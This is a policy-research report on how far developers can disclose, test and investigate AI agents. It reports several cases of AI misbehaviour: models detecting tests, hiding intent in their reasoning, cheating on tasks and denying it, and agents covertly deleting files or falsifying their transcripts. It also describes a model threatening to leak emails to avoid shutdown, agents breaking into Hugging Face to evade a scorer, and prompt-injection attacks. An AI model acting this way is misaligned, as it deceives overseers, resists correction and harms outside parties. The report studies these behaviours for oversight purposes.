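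The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were most common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Two of these fields record capability benchmarks and known incidents rather than safety practices. The researchers found information in all eight fields for Claude Code, but in only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. Across the eight fields, 66% of entries were empty for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

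| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| A system card for the agent, not just its model | 4 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary browser | 6 |
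| No documented way to stop the agent | 4 |

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the indexed agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The count of four agents with a dedicated card may be too high. In one case study, Staufer and colleagues credit only two agents with such a card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their entry for Claude Code cites the system card for the Opus 4.5 model, and that card has a section on the misuse of agents.

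Security and privacy certificates are more common than safety evaluations, and only five agents had no documented compliance standards. But most of these certificates cover how a company protects its systems and data. An office manager could learn from such a certificate that job applications would be stored securely, but not whether the agent would rank them fairly.

For the 2024 edition of *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined 67 systems. They found a public safety policy for 19.4% of them, internal safety evaluations for 7.5% and external ones for 9%. Some accounts mistakenly attribute these results to the 2025 edition, as "under 20%" for safety policies and "under 10%" for safety evaluations. In the 2025 edition, half the agents had a published safety framework. That doesn't show that developers became more open, because the 2024 sample included 18 academic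 projects, while the 2025 sample consists of prominent products. The researchers also changed most of the fields they recorded.

### How control affects disclosure

A developer can describe only the parts of an agent it can see, so a company that controls more of the product should be able to disclose more. The three case studies in the 2025 Index partly support this.

OpenAI builds both the model and the harness for ChatGPT Agent, and runs the agent on its own virtual computer. The agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI published a system card for the agent that covers risks including false statements, unfairness, hacking skills, help with weapons of mass destruction and attempts to talk the agent out of its rules. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where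 the requests came from. However, the agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat window, so users may not realise when a request will have real consequences.

HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, controls only part of its Breeze agents. OpenAI supplies the models, and customers configure the agents by filling in templates. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can have an agent run unattended whenever a record changes. HubSpot publishes its compliance certificates and reports that PacketLabs tested its security, but it doesn't publish the methods or findings of those tests. HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use Breeze, and customers can't inspect the model. A full description of a working Breeze agent would therefore need information from at least HubSpot, OpenAI and the customer.

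Perplexity disclosed little about the agent in Comet, the browser in the dispute with Amazon, although the company had a good deal of control. It makes the browser, so it has direct access to the setting in which the agent works. The agent operates at L4 to L5, and users can't easily intervene once it has started. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark results for it. Perplexity has published research on preventing prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions, but outside researchers found several prompt-injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025. Perplexity could presumably have tested for them too, so a lack of access doesn't explain why it published no results.

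All four agents in the Index with system cards come from companies that develop their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). Moonshot AI also develops its own models, but its agent tied for the least safety information. Owning the model seems to make thorough disclosure easier, but a company still has to choose to disclose.

### Transparency about the underlying models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how transparent they are about their main foundation model (roughly what EU law calls a "general-purpose AI model"). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover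 what happens when people use it.

Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

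In 2024 the average was 58, but the two editions are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter, introduced 55 new ones and assessed a different group of companies. Some companies did become less open, though. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it used to train its model.

Companies disclosed particularly little about what happens after release, when many of an agent's risks arise. On average, they earned only 25% of the points for data on how people use their models and 29% of the points for the impact of that use. None published detailed statistics on the amount of use. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat the evaluation.

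A company can disclose much more about its model than about its agent, or the reverse. IBM earned nearly every point for its model, but its agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, is one of the four products in the AI Agent Index with no documented way to stop an agent. OpenAI earned barely a third of the points for its model, but it developed two of the four agents with system cards.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best in the model index, but enterprise platforms had the largest gaps in the AI Agent Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand information about models because they take on some of the risk. Customers of agent platforms may demand similar information and receive it privately, in which case it would not appear in the AI Agent Index.

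### What published documents can't show

Published documents may leave out much of what a company does. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release about the 2025 AI Agent Index, accuses developers of "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. The Index can't establish this, because its researchers recorded only that they had found no public information. A developer might have tested its agent and kept the results private or shared them only with customers, or it might never have tested the agent at all.

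The figure of 21 agents with no documented AI disclosure should be read with the same caution, because some of them may identify themselves as AI even though their developers have not documented it. The figure therefore does not establish that most agents do not disclose that they are AI, as Staufer and colleagues summarise it.

Developers' documents can also be incomplete or wrong. Perplexity publishes the names its bots use when they visit websites. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, reported that Perplexity also ran undeclared bots under generic names to get around blocks. Anthropic states that its bots respect robots.txt, a file that lists pages a website's operator wants bots to avoid. Some operators have reported periods when those bots appeared to ignore their wishes. Staufer and colleagues included these reports alongside the companies' statements. An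 audit of only the companies' own documents would have missed them.

Both audits predate August 2026, when Article 50, the EU rule on telling people they are dealing with AI, took effect. As of early December, no known audit had compared agents' disclosures before and after that date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses AI companies, appeared in July, too early to show any effect.

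Another 2026 audit scores 100 agents on security rather than disclosure. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that 98% of them combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take outbound actions. An attacker could exploit this combination by hiding instructions in a job application that make an office agent leak the other applications. This finding is useful to the hiring firm, but it doesn't show whether the agent tells candidates that it is an AI.

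Repeating the AI Agent Index would only partly show whether Article 50 is working. The Article requires providers to build disclosure into their systems, but not to publish how they do it. An agent could comply fully while its Index entry stayed blank, and a developer could publish an excellent policy that its agent often failed to follow. To measure compliance, auditors would have to give agents realistic tasks, such as corresponding with job applicants, and read the messages the agents sent.

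### Withheld and nonexistent information

A law can fill a gap in the public record only if someone has the missing information. In the model index, some companies made clear that they were choosing not to publish it. Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary, and Amazon acknowledged not disclosing it for 33. Google gave more specific reasons for some omissions, arguing, for example, that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods or help attackers reverse-engineer its models. A law could require companies to publish such information or, where secrecy is justified, to give it to a regulator in confidence.

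Researchers can sometimes obtain hard-to-find information by asking companies for it. Companies that prepared their own reports for the model index scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. This may be partly because secretive companies are less likely to participate. But Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that participating companies disclosed information that outsiders would have struggled or been unable to find.

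In other cases, a different company has the information. IBM and Writer reported that they lack data from deployers on how much their models are used and for what. Wan and colleagues give a developer credit if it admits such a gap and names the party that could fill it. This rule is sensible because a regulator then knows whom to ask, and it doesn't penalise a company for failing to publish what it doesn't have. However, a company could use it as an excuse for never asking its customers.

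Some information is unpublished because nobody has produced it. Google said it left out some information because the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact and some effects of its models' use are complex to measure. No company in the model index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A large overlap could inflate the results because the model might have seen the answers. Developers have the training data and know which tests they used, so they could at least estimate the overlap. If they haven't, a law would have to require them to measure it as well as publish the result.

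The hardest case is information that nobody could have had in time, such as how the office agent would rank this particular firm's applicants. Even afterwards, the information exists only if someone recorded it, so no court order can recover unrecorded behavioural drift of the kind Nannini and colleagues describe. A duty to keep records would help more than a duty to publish them, but it has to apply before the agent starts work.

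The AI Agent Index doesn't show why a result is missing. "None" means that the researchers confirmed that no result exists, while "none found" could mean that a result is secret or that nobody has produced it. For the 25 agents without published internal safety results, however, the impossibility of testing every use is a weak excuse. A platform company can test its own templates and default settings on typical tasks, even though it can't test every agent that its customers will build. The developers of the other five agents couldn't foresee every use of their products either, but they published at least some results.

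## Experiments on tests and stated reasoning

A developer can publish honest test results and still give a false picture of its agent. The tests may cover too few situations, or the agent may behave differently outside testing. Even if a law demands fuller disclosure, the developer can disclose only what it knows. Recent experiments give a rough idea of how limited that knowledge is.

### What testing before release can establish

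The following three calculations concern an imaginary office agent. The numbers are round and don't describe any actual product.

#### Calculation 1: possible sequences of tools

An agent that has 20 tools and uses one at each of 10 steps can follow 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>13</sup>, possible sequences. A developer that ran a million tests a second would need about four months to try each sequence once. This count excludes differences in what the agent types into each tool and what the tool returns. Depending on those details, the sequence "open folder, read file, send email" could produce a helpful reply or leak a confidential file.

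Most of the ten trillion sequences are pointless or nearly identical, so there is little reason to test them all. The developer can test a sample, much as a pollster interviews a thousand voters. The sample won't show everything the agent might do, but the developer may still be able to use it to estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

#### Calculation 2: small errors in long jobs

If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, about 82% of 200-step jobs (0.999<sup>200</sup>) will contain no errors. At 99% reliability per step, that share falls to about 13%.

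Errors are rarely independent in practice. An agent that misreads its instructions early on may go wrong repeatedly in that job and not at all in the next. With the same average error rate, the share of error-free jobs could range from 80%, if every error fell in a different job, to 99.9%, if they all fell in the same few. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case. But when errors cluster, the jobs that go wrong contain more of them.

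#### Calculation 3: showing that a failure is rare

Suppose the developer wants to show that the agent fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>. This drops below 5% at about 30,000 trials, so the developer needs that many without a failure to support its claim with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total.

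A large company could do this much testing. If each job takes ten minutes, 100 copies of the agent could finish 30,000 jobs in about two days. Making the test jobs resemble the real ones is harder. The result holds only for settings like those tested, so a developer that tests the agent on tidy sample inboxes learns little about how it would behave at a firm with ten years of disordered mail. The developer would also have to repeat much of the testing after replacing the model.

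### The AI Act's duty of accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The choice of metric matters a great deal for agents. The provider of the agent in the second calculation could truthfully declare either 99.9% accuracy per step or 82% per job, and a customer would probably decide differently depending on which figure they read.

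Measuring accuracy also requires being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Gardhouse and colleagues think accuracy measures suit image recognition and credit scoring but not many of the tasks people give to agents, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, which involves balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They add that the Act doesn't define consistency. Testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so consistency scores have the same weaknesses as accuracy and robustness scores.

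The hiring firm has a similar problem, since recruiters would disagree about the correct ranking of its applicants. But some parts of the agent's job have right answers. A tester can check whether it read every application and sent each letter to the right person. Article 15 could work reasonably well for these parts, as long as the provider doesn't present test results on them as a measure of the whole job.

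An average can also hide uneven performance. An agent may do one task better than a human and fail badly at another that looks no harder, a pattern researchers call "jaggedness". Model providers must give companies that build on their models a good understanding of those models' capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a provider could report strong results across many tasks with only general caveats, and that its customers have few ways to demand more.

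Robustness fits agents better because it concerns how stable a system's behaviour is when conditions change, and doesn't require a single correct answer. But the Act describes it mainly as resilience to technical faults, which providers can achieve with backups and fail-safes. An agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended has no technical fault in this sense. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins at customers' expense, though each algorithm might have passed a test on its own.

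Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to manage risks continuously, but it covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. It may therefore miss harms that arise from a customer's combination of files, tools and permissions. The Code of Practice's testing duties are more open-ended, but they apply to the model.

### Agents that recognise tests

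Estimating a failure rate from a sample assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as it does at work. This assumption has become weaker because newer models often recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published results on how models reason during tests. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may adjust their answers accordingly.

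A model that considers whether it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure whether this awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices. An investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activity to review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is not comparable with AISI's 96%, which came from a different test and counted any consideration of being evaluated.

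These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the LessWrong user cheema (2026). Cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure awareness, but objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader who learns that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts can't tell whether the model would behave worse in ordinary use, or by how much.

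Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of a test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, had tried to attack real people's software. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that can mistake the real world for a test might do so while working for a customer.

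An agent that behaves well throughout a test may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. The score alone doesn't show which, and running 30,000 trials wouldn't settle the question if the agent suspected a test in most of them.

### Whether written reasoning is a true explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text reliably showed why an agent did something, a developer could explain decisions it had been unable to predict. This would provide much of what accountability requires in Bovens's sense, which concerns explaining past conduct.

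Anthropic researchers tested an earlier generation of models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked each model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave a plausible argument for the answer but left out the hint.

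Those models are obsolete, but another experiment from the same year shows how training can make written reasoning less truthful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure on a model's written reasoning.

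This result suggests a risk for regulators. If a law required companies to publish their agents' reasoning, or courts treated an incriminating line in it as proof of a defect, developers would have a motive to train models to write more presentable reasoning, which could make the published text less truthful.

Other findings suggest that written reasoning may become less informative even without such pressure. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. OpenAI also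 found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

Asking an agent afterwards what it did may not produce an honest answer. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. When AISI instructed recent models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, they did so better than earlier models but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave things out without such an instruction. It considers monitoring useful where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Agents that do long, complicated jobs may therefore reveal more in their reasoning than those that make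 a quick judgement.

Ranking a job applicant is closer to a quick judgement. Suppose the office agent wrote that it had ranked a candidate low for lack of experience, when the actual reason was a career break. The firm couldn't discover this from the explanation, but it could rerun the ranking several times with the break removed and see whether the candidate moved up. This would be better evidence of the cause than anything the agent wrote, though the firm would need the original applications, the instruction and the same version of the model.

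### Differences between models

Two agents with similar marketing can behave very differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

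*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan averages the results across scenarios and has published scores for 20 models, including the following:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
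| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little because the margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. By the third calculation, a model that completed 125 independent runs without cheating could still have a true rate of up to about 2.4%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

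Differences within a single company matter as much as those between companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a platform that says only that its agent "uses Gemini" discloses very little. A platform that switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would change its agent's behaviour even if its marketing stayed the same. How models rank also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, which a single safety score would not show.

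Instructions also affect how often a model cheats, and the system provider and the customer partly control them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and varied only the instructions. Stricter wording reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four of the models cheated more. A cheating rate therefore describes a model with particular instructions in a particular setting, and it may change if a customer rewrites the instructions.

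Even counting the cheats is difficult. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and builds tasks in which software can detect certain cheats automatically. AISI treats its counts as a lower bound because its monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST says its figures are what its tool detected and should not be read as absolute claims about any model.

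Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Still, the tracker shows that much of the information missing from developers' published documents can be obtained.

### Teams of agents

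Companies increasingly have several agents share a job, and tests of each agent alone may not predict what the team does. Each agent might leave a problem for another to handle, as people in groups sometimes do. A company could try naming one agent as safety lead or giving the whole team a written safety specification. Adding more checkers may achieve little if none of them is responsible for acting on what it finds.

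Cheating can also spread within a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, 33% cheated when the record was empty and they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including models that rarely cheated alone.

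Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of the agents that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer still cheated. This casts some doubt on the hope, in Cranefield and Oren's work on accountable agents, that software could do much of the questioning. Cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

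Vaid changed only what the agents saw, so the experiments are good evidence that exposure caused the cheating. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in business, where a team might not share a full record of its work. A provider therefore can't describe a team by combining the documents for its members. It has to test the team together, and the results may change when a customer adds another agent.

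### What laboratory settings leave out

Most of these experiments leave out the user. In practice, users interrupt agents, correct them and notice when a result looks wrong, so the experiments may overstate how much damage an agent would do. Users also widen agents' permissions and give vague instructions, so the experiments may instead understate the damage.

The rate of misbehavior in a laboratory test also depends on how often the test offers a chance to misbehave. Gray Swan's scenarios are designed to reveal cheating, and nobody knows how many ordinary jobs offer a similar chance. One of the few comparisons comes from a LessWrong post, *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Severe cases of evading a monitor and of misrepresenting success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing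 agent had approved their work. These rates are far below the worst laboratory results, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would still receive many false reports at a rate of 2%.

Testers could make their settings more realistic, but this can put real systems at risk. AISI once gave agents internet access during cybersecurity tests, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. Tighter containment protects outsiders but makes the test less like the agent's eventual working conditions. Missing connections and inconsistent data may also help a model recognise that it is in a test.

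Testers also examine mainly the situations they have thought of. One of the starkest cases of cheating that AISI has described occurred in a test that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. Impossible tasks, such as filing a claim in a system that is down, are common in ordinary offices.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

Defenders of testing can reply that a developer doesn't need to predict everything its agent might do. A bridge engineer works out the heaviest load the bridge can bear and puts up a weight limit, without predicting every lorry that will cross. Similarly, a developer could search for the worst things an agent does and restrict its permissions so it can't do them.

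Tests are quite good at showing that an agent can behave harmfully. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude read in a simulated company's emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment was artificial and doesn't show how often this would happen in real workplaces. But knowing that it can happen gives a developer reason to keep personal emails out of the agent's reach, or to require approval before the agent sends messages.

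Another advantage over predictions is that permissions can work whether or not the agent recognises a test or explains itself truthfully. Suppose the harness lets the office agent draft letters but not send them. Then in all ten trillion sequences in the first calculation, no refusal goes out until a person releases it. The developer can check this restriction with ordinary software tests, without sampling the agent's behaviour across thousands of firms.

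This reply is persuasive for actions that the harness can recognise and stop, such as sending, paying or deleting. But it depends on the barrier working, and some have failed in real incidents. It is also much less persuasive for harm that an agent causes within its permissions. The office agent can rank applications unfairly even if it is only allowed to read them, and a manager who releases 300 letters at once will release the unfair ones with the rest. For that kind of harm, the provider would have to test the rankings directly, and the firm would have to repeat the test on its own applicants.

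A developer can therefore describe a general-purpose agent truthfully if it states the conditions under which each claim holds. It could say that the agent can't send mail without approval under the default settings, that the agent cheated in a certain share of runs on named tests, and that nobody has tested the agent on the customer's own files. The first claim doesn't apply to customers who turn on automatic approval.

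## Incident investigations and field trials

Customers will use an agent in conditions that nobody tested, however carefully its developer reports the test results. When something goes wrong, someone has to work out what the agent did and why. In the hiring case, that would mean explaining to a candidate, perhaps months later, how a one-line instruction led to a rejection. The most thorough reconstructions so far concern much larger incidents, and they left important questions open even though the investigators were experts and the companies cooperated.

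### Causes and records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other fields where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes:

- System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness.
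- Contextual factors belong to a particular job. The task may be vague, the agent may have more tools than it needs, or a web page may contain malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

One event can have causes in all three classes. Suppose the office agent ranked a candidate low after a career break. Training might have led the model to favour unbroken careers, the manager's instruction contained no criteria, and the agent might have misread a gap in the dates as missing experience. The model provider could correct the first cause and the firm could correct the second, so it matters which one led to the low ranking.

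An investigator needs three kinds of record. Activity logs contain all inputs to and outputs from the model and the harness, including any written reasoning. System documentation identifies the exact model version, its settings and recent changes. Information about tools covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it and what state it was in before and after. In serious cases, the investigator may also need access to the model to run the job again. In the career-break case, the platform company would have most of the logs, the model provider would have the version history, and the firm would have the applications folder, though its contents might have changed since. Ezell and colleagues propose including a redacted log in the incident report and having companies keep the complete one for investigators.

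Public information is a poor basis for investigating incidents. Ezell and colleagues used it to try their method on EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could suggest causes in each class, but couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults probably need different repairs.

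Even a company with all the records may not find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together caused the problem.

Investigations also face practical obstacles. Logs contain personal data, companies worry about liability for what they write down, and regulators may lack the expertise to understand the records. Many developers delete their records early. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so if a candidate complained after two months, the records might already have been deleted.

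### Reporting serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
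- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first but must then investigate. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

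The causal link is hard to establish for an agent because the model, the missing criteria and the permission to send mail may each have been necessary for the harm. Each company can truthfully say that the harm depended on another company's choice. The words "directly or indirectly" and "reasonable likelihood" should stop a provider from using this as an excuse, because its model doesn't have to be the only cause and the provider doesn't have to be certain that the model was a cause at all.

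The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The draft interprets indirect causes broadly. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the harm. By the same reasoning, the agent would have indirectly harmed the rejected candidate even if a manager approved its skewed ranking.

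Detecting an incident may be harder than linking it to the system. Deployers must tell the provider about serious incidents they identify, and unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. But the firm in this example would have seen only a few hundred ordinary rejections. Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little effect on such agents until the rules for listed uses apply in December 2027.

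Providers of systemic-risk models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the Code of Practice, under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of root causes. They point out that the EU had not yet described how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on. Two incidents in July 2026 illustrate some of the work involved.

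### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified software weakness. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The break-in led California to sue OpenAI. OpenAI let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the agents' behaviour.

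METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, plus a copy of a message board that the agents had set up. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

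OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It withheld some details of how it had trained the main model and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, METR had plenty of evidence about context and the agents' errors, but very little about system factors.

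#### What METR found

OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The problem began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, then began sharing what they learned and assigning each other work. Some gave up their own chance of a good score to run experiments for the group.

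METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They could already produce the answers, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. The attack was meant to help them get past this check. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by simply submitting their answers.

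Hugging Face's own records could show which systems the intruders reached, but the motive appears only in the agents' reasoning and messages, which OpenAI held. OpenAI's records also show agents acknowledging that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joining it. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

#### What stayed uncertain

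METR's main difficulty was the amount of material. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), so the investigators had to have AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and one agent summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

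The records were also incomplete and partly false. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents had experimented with altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one action that differed from what the agent had done. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

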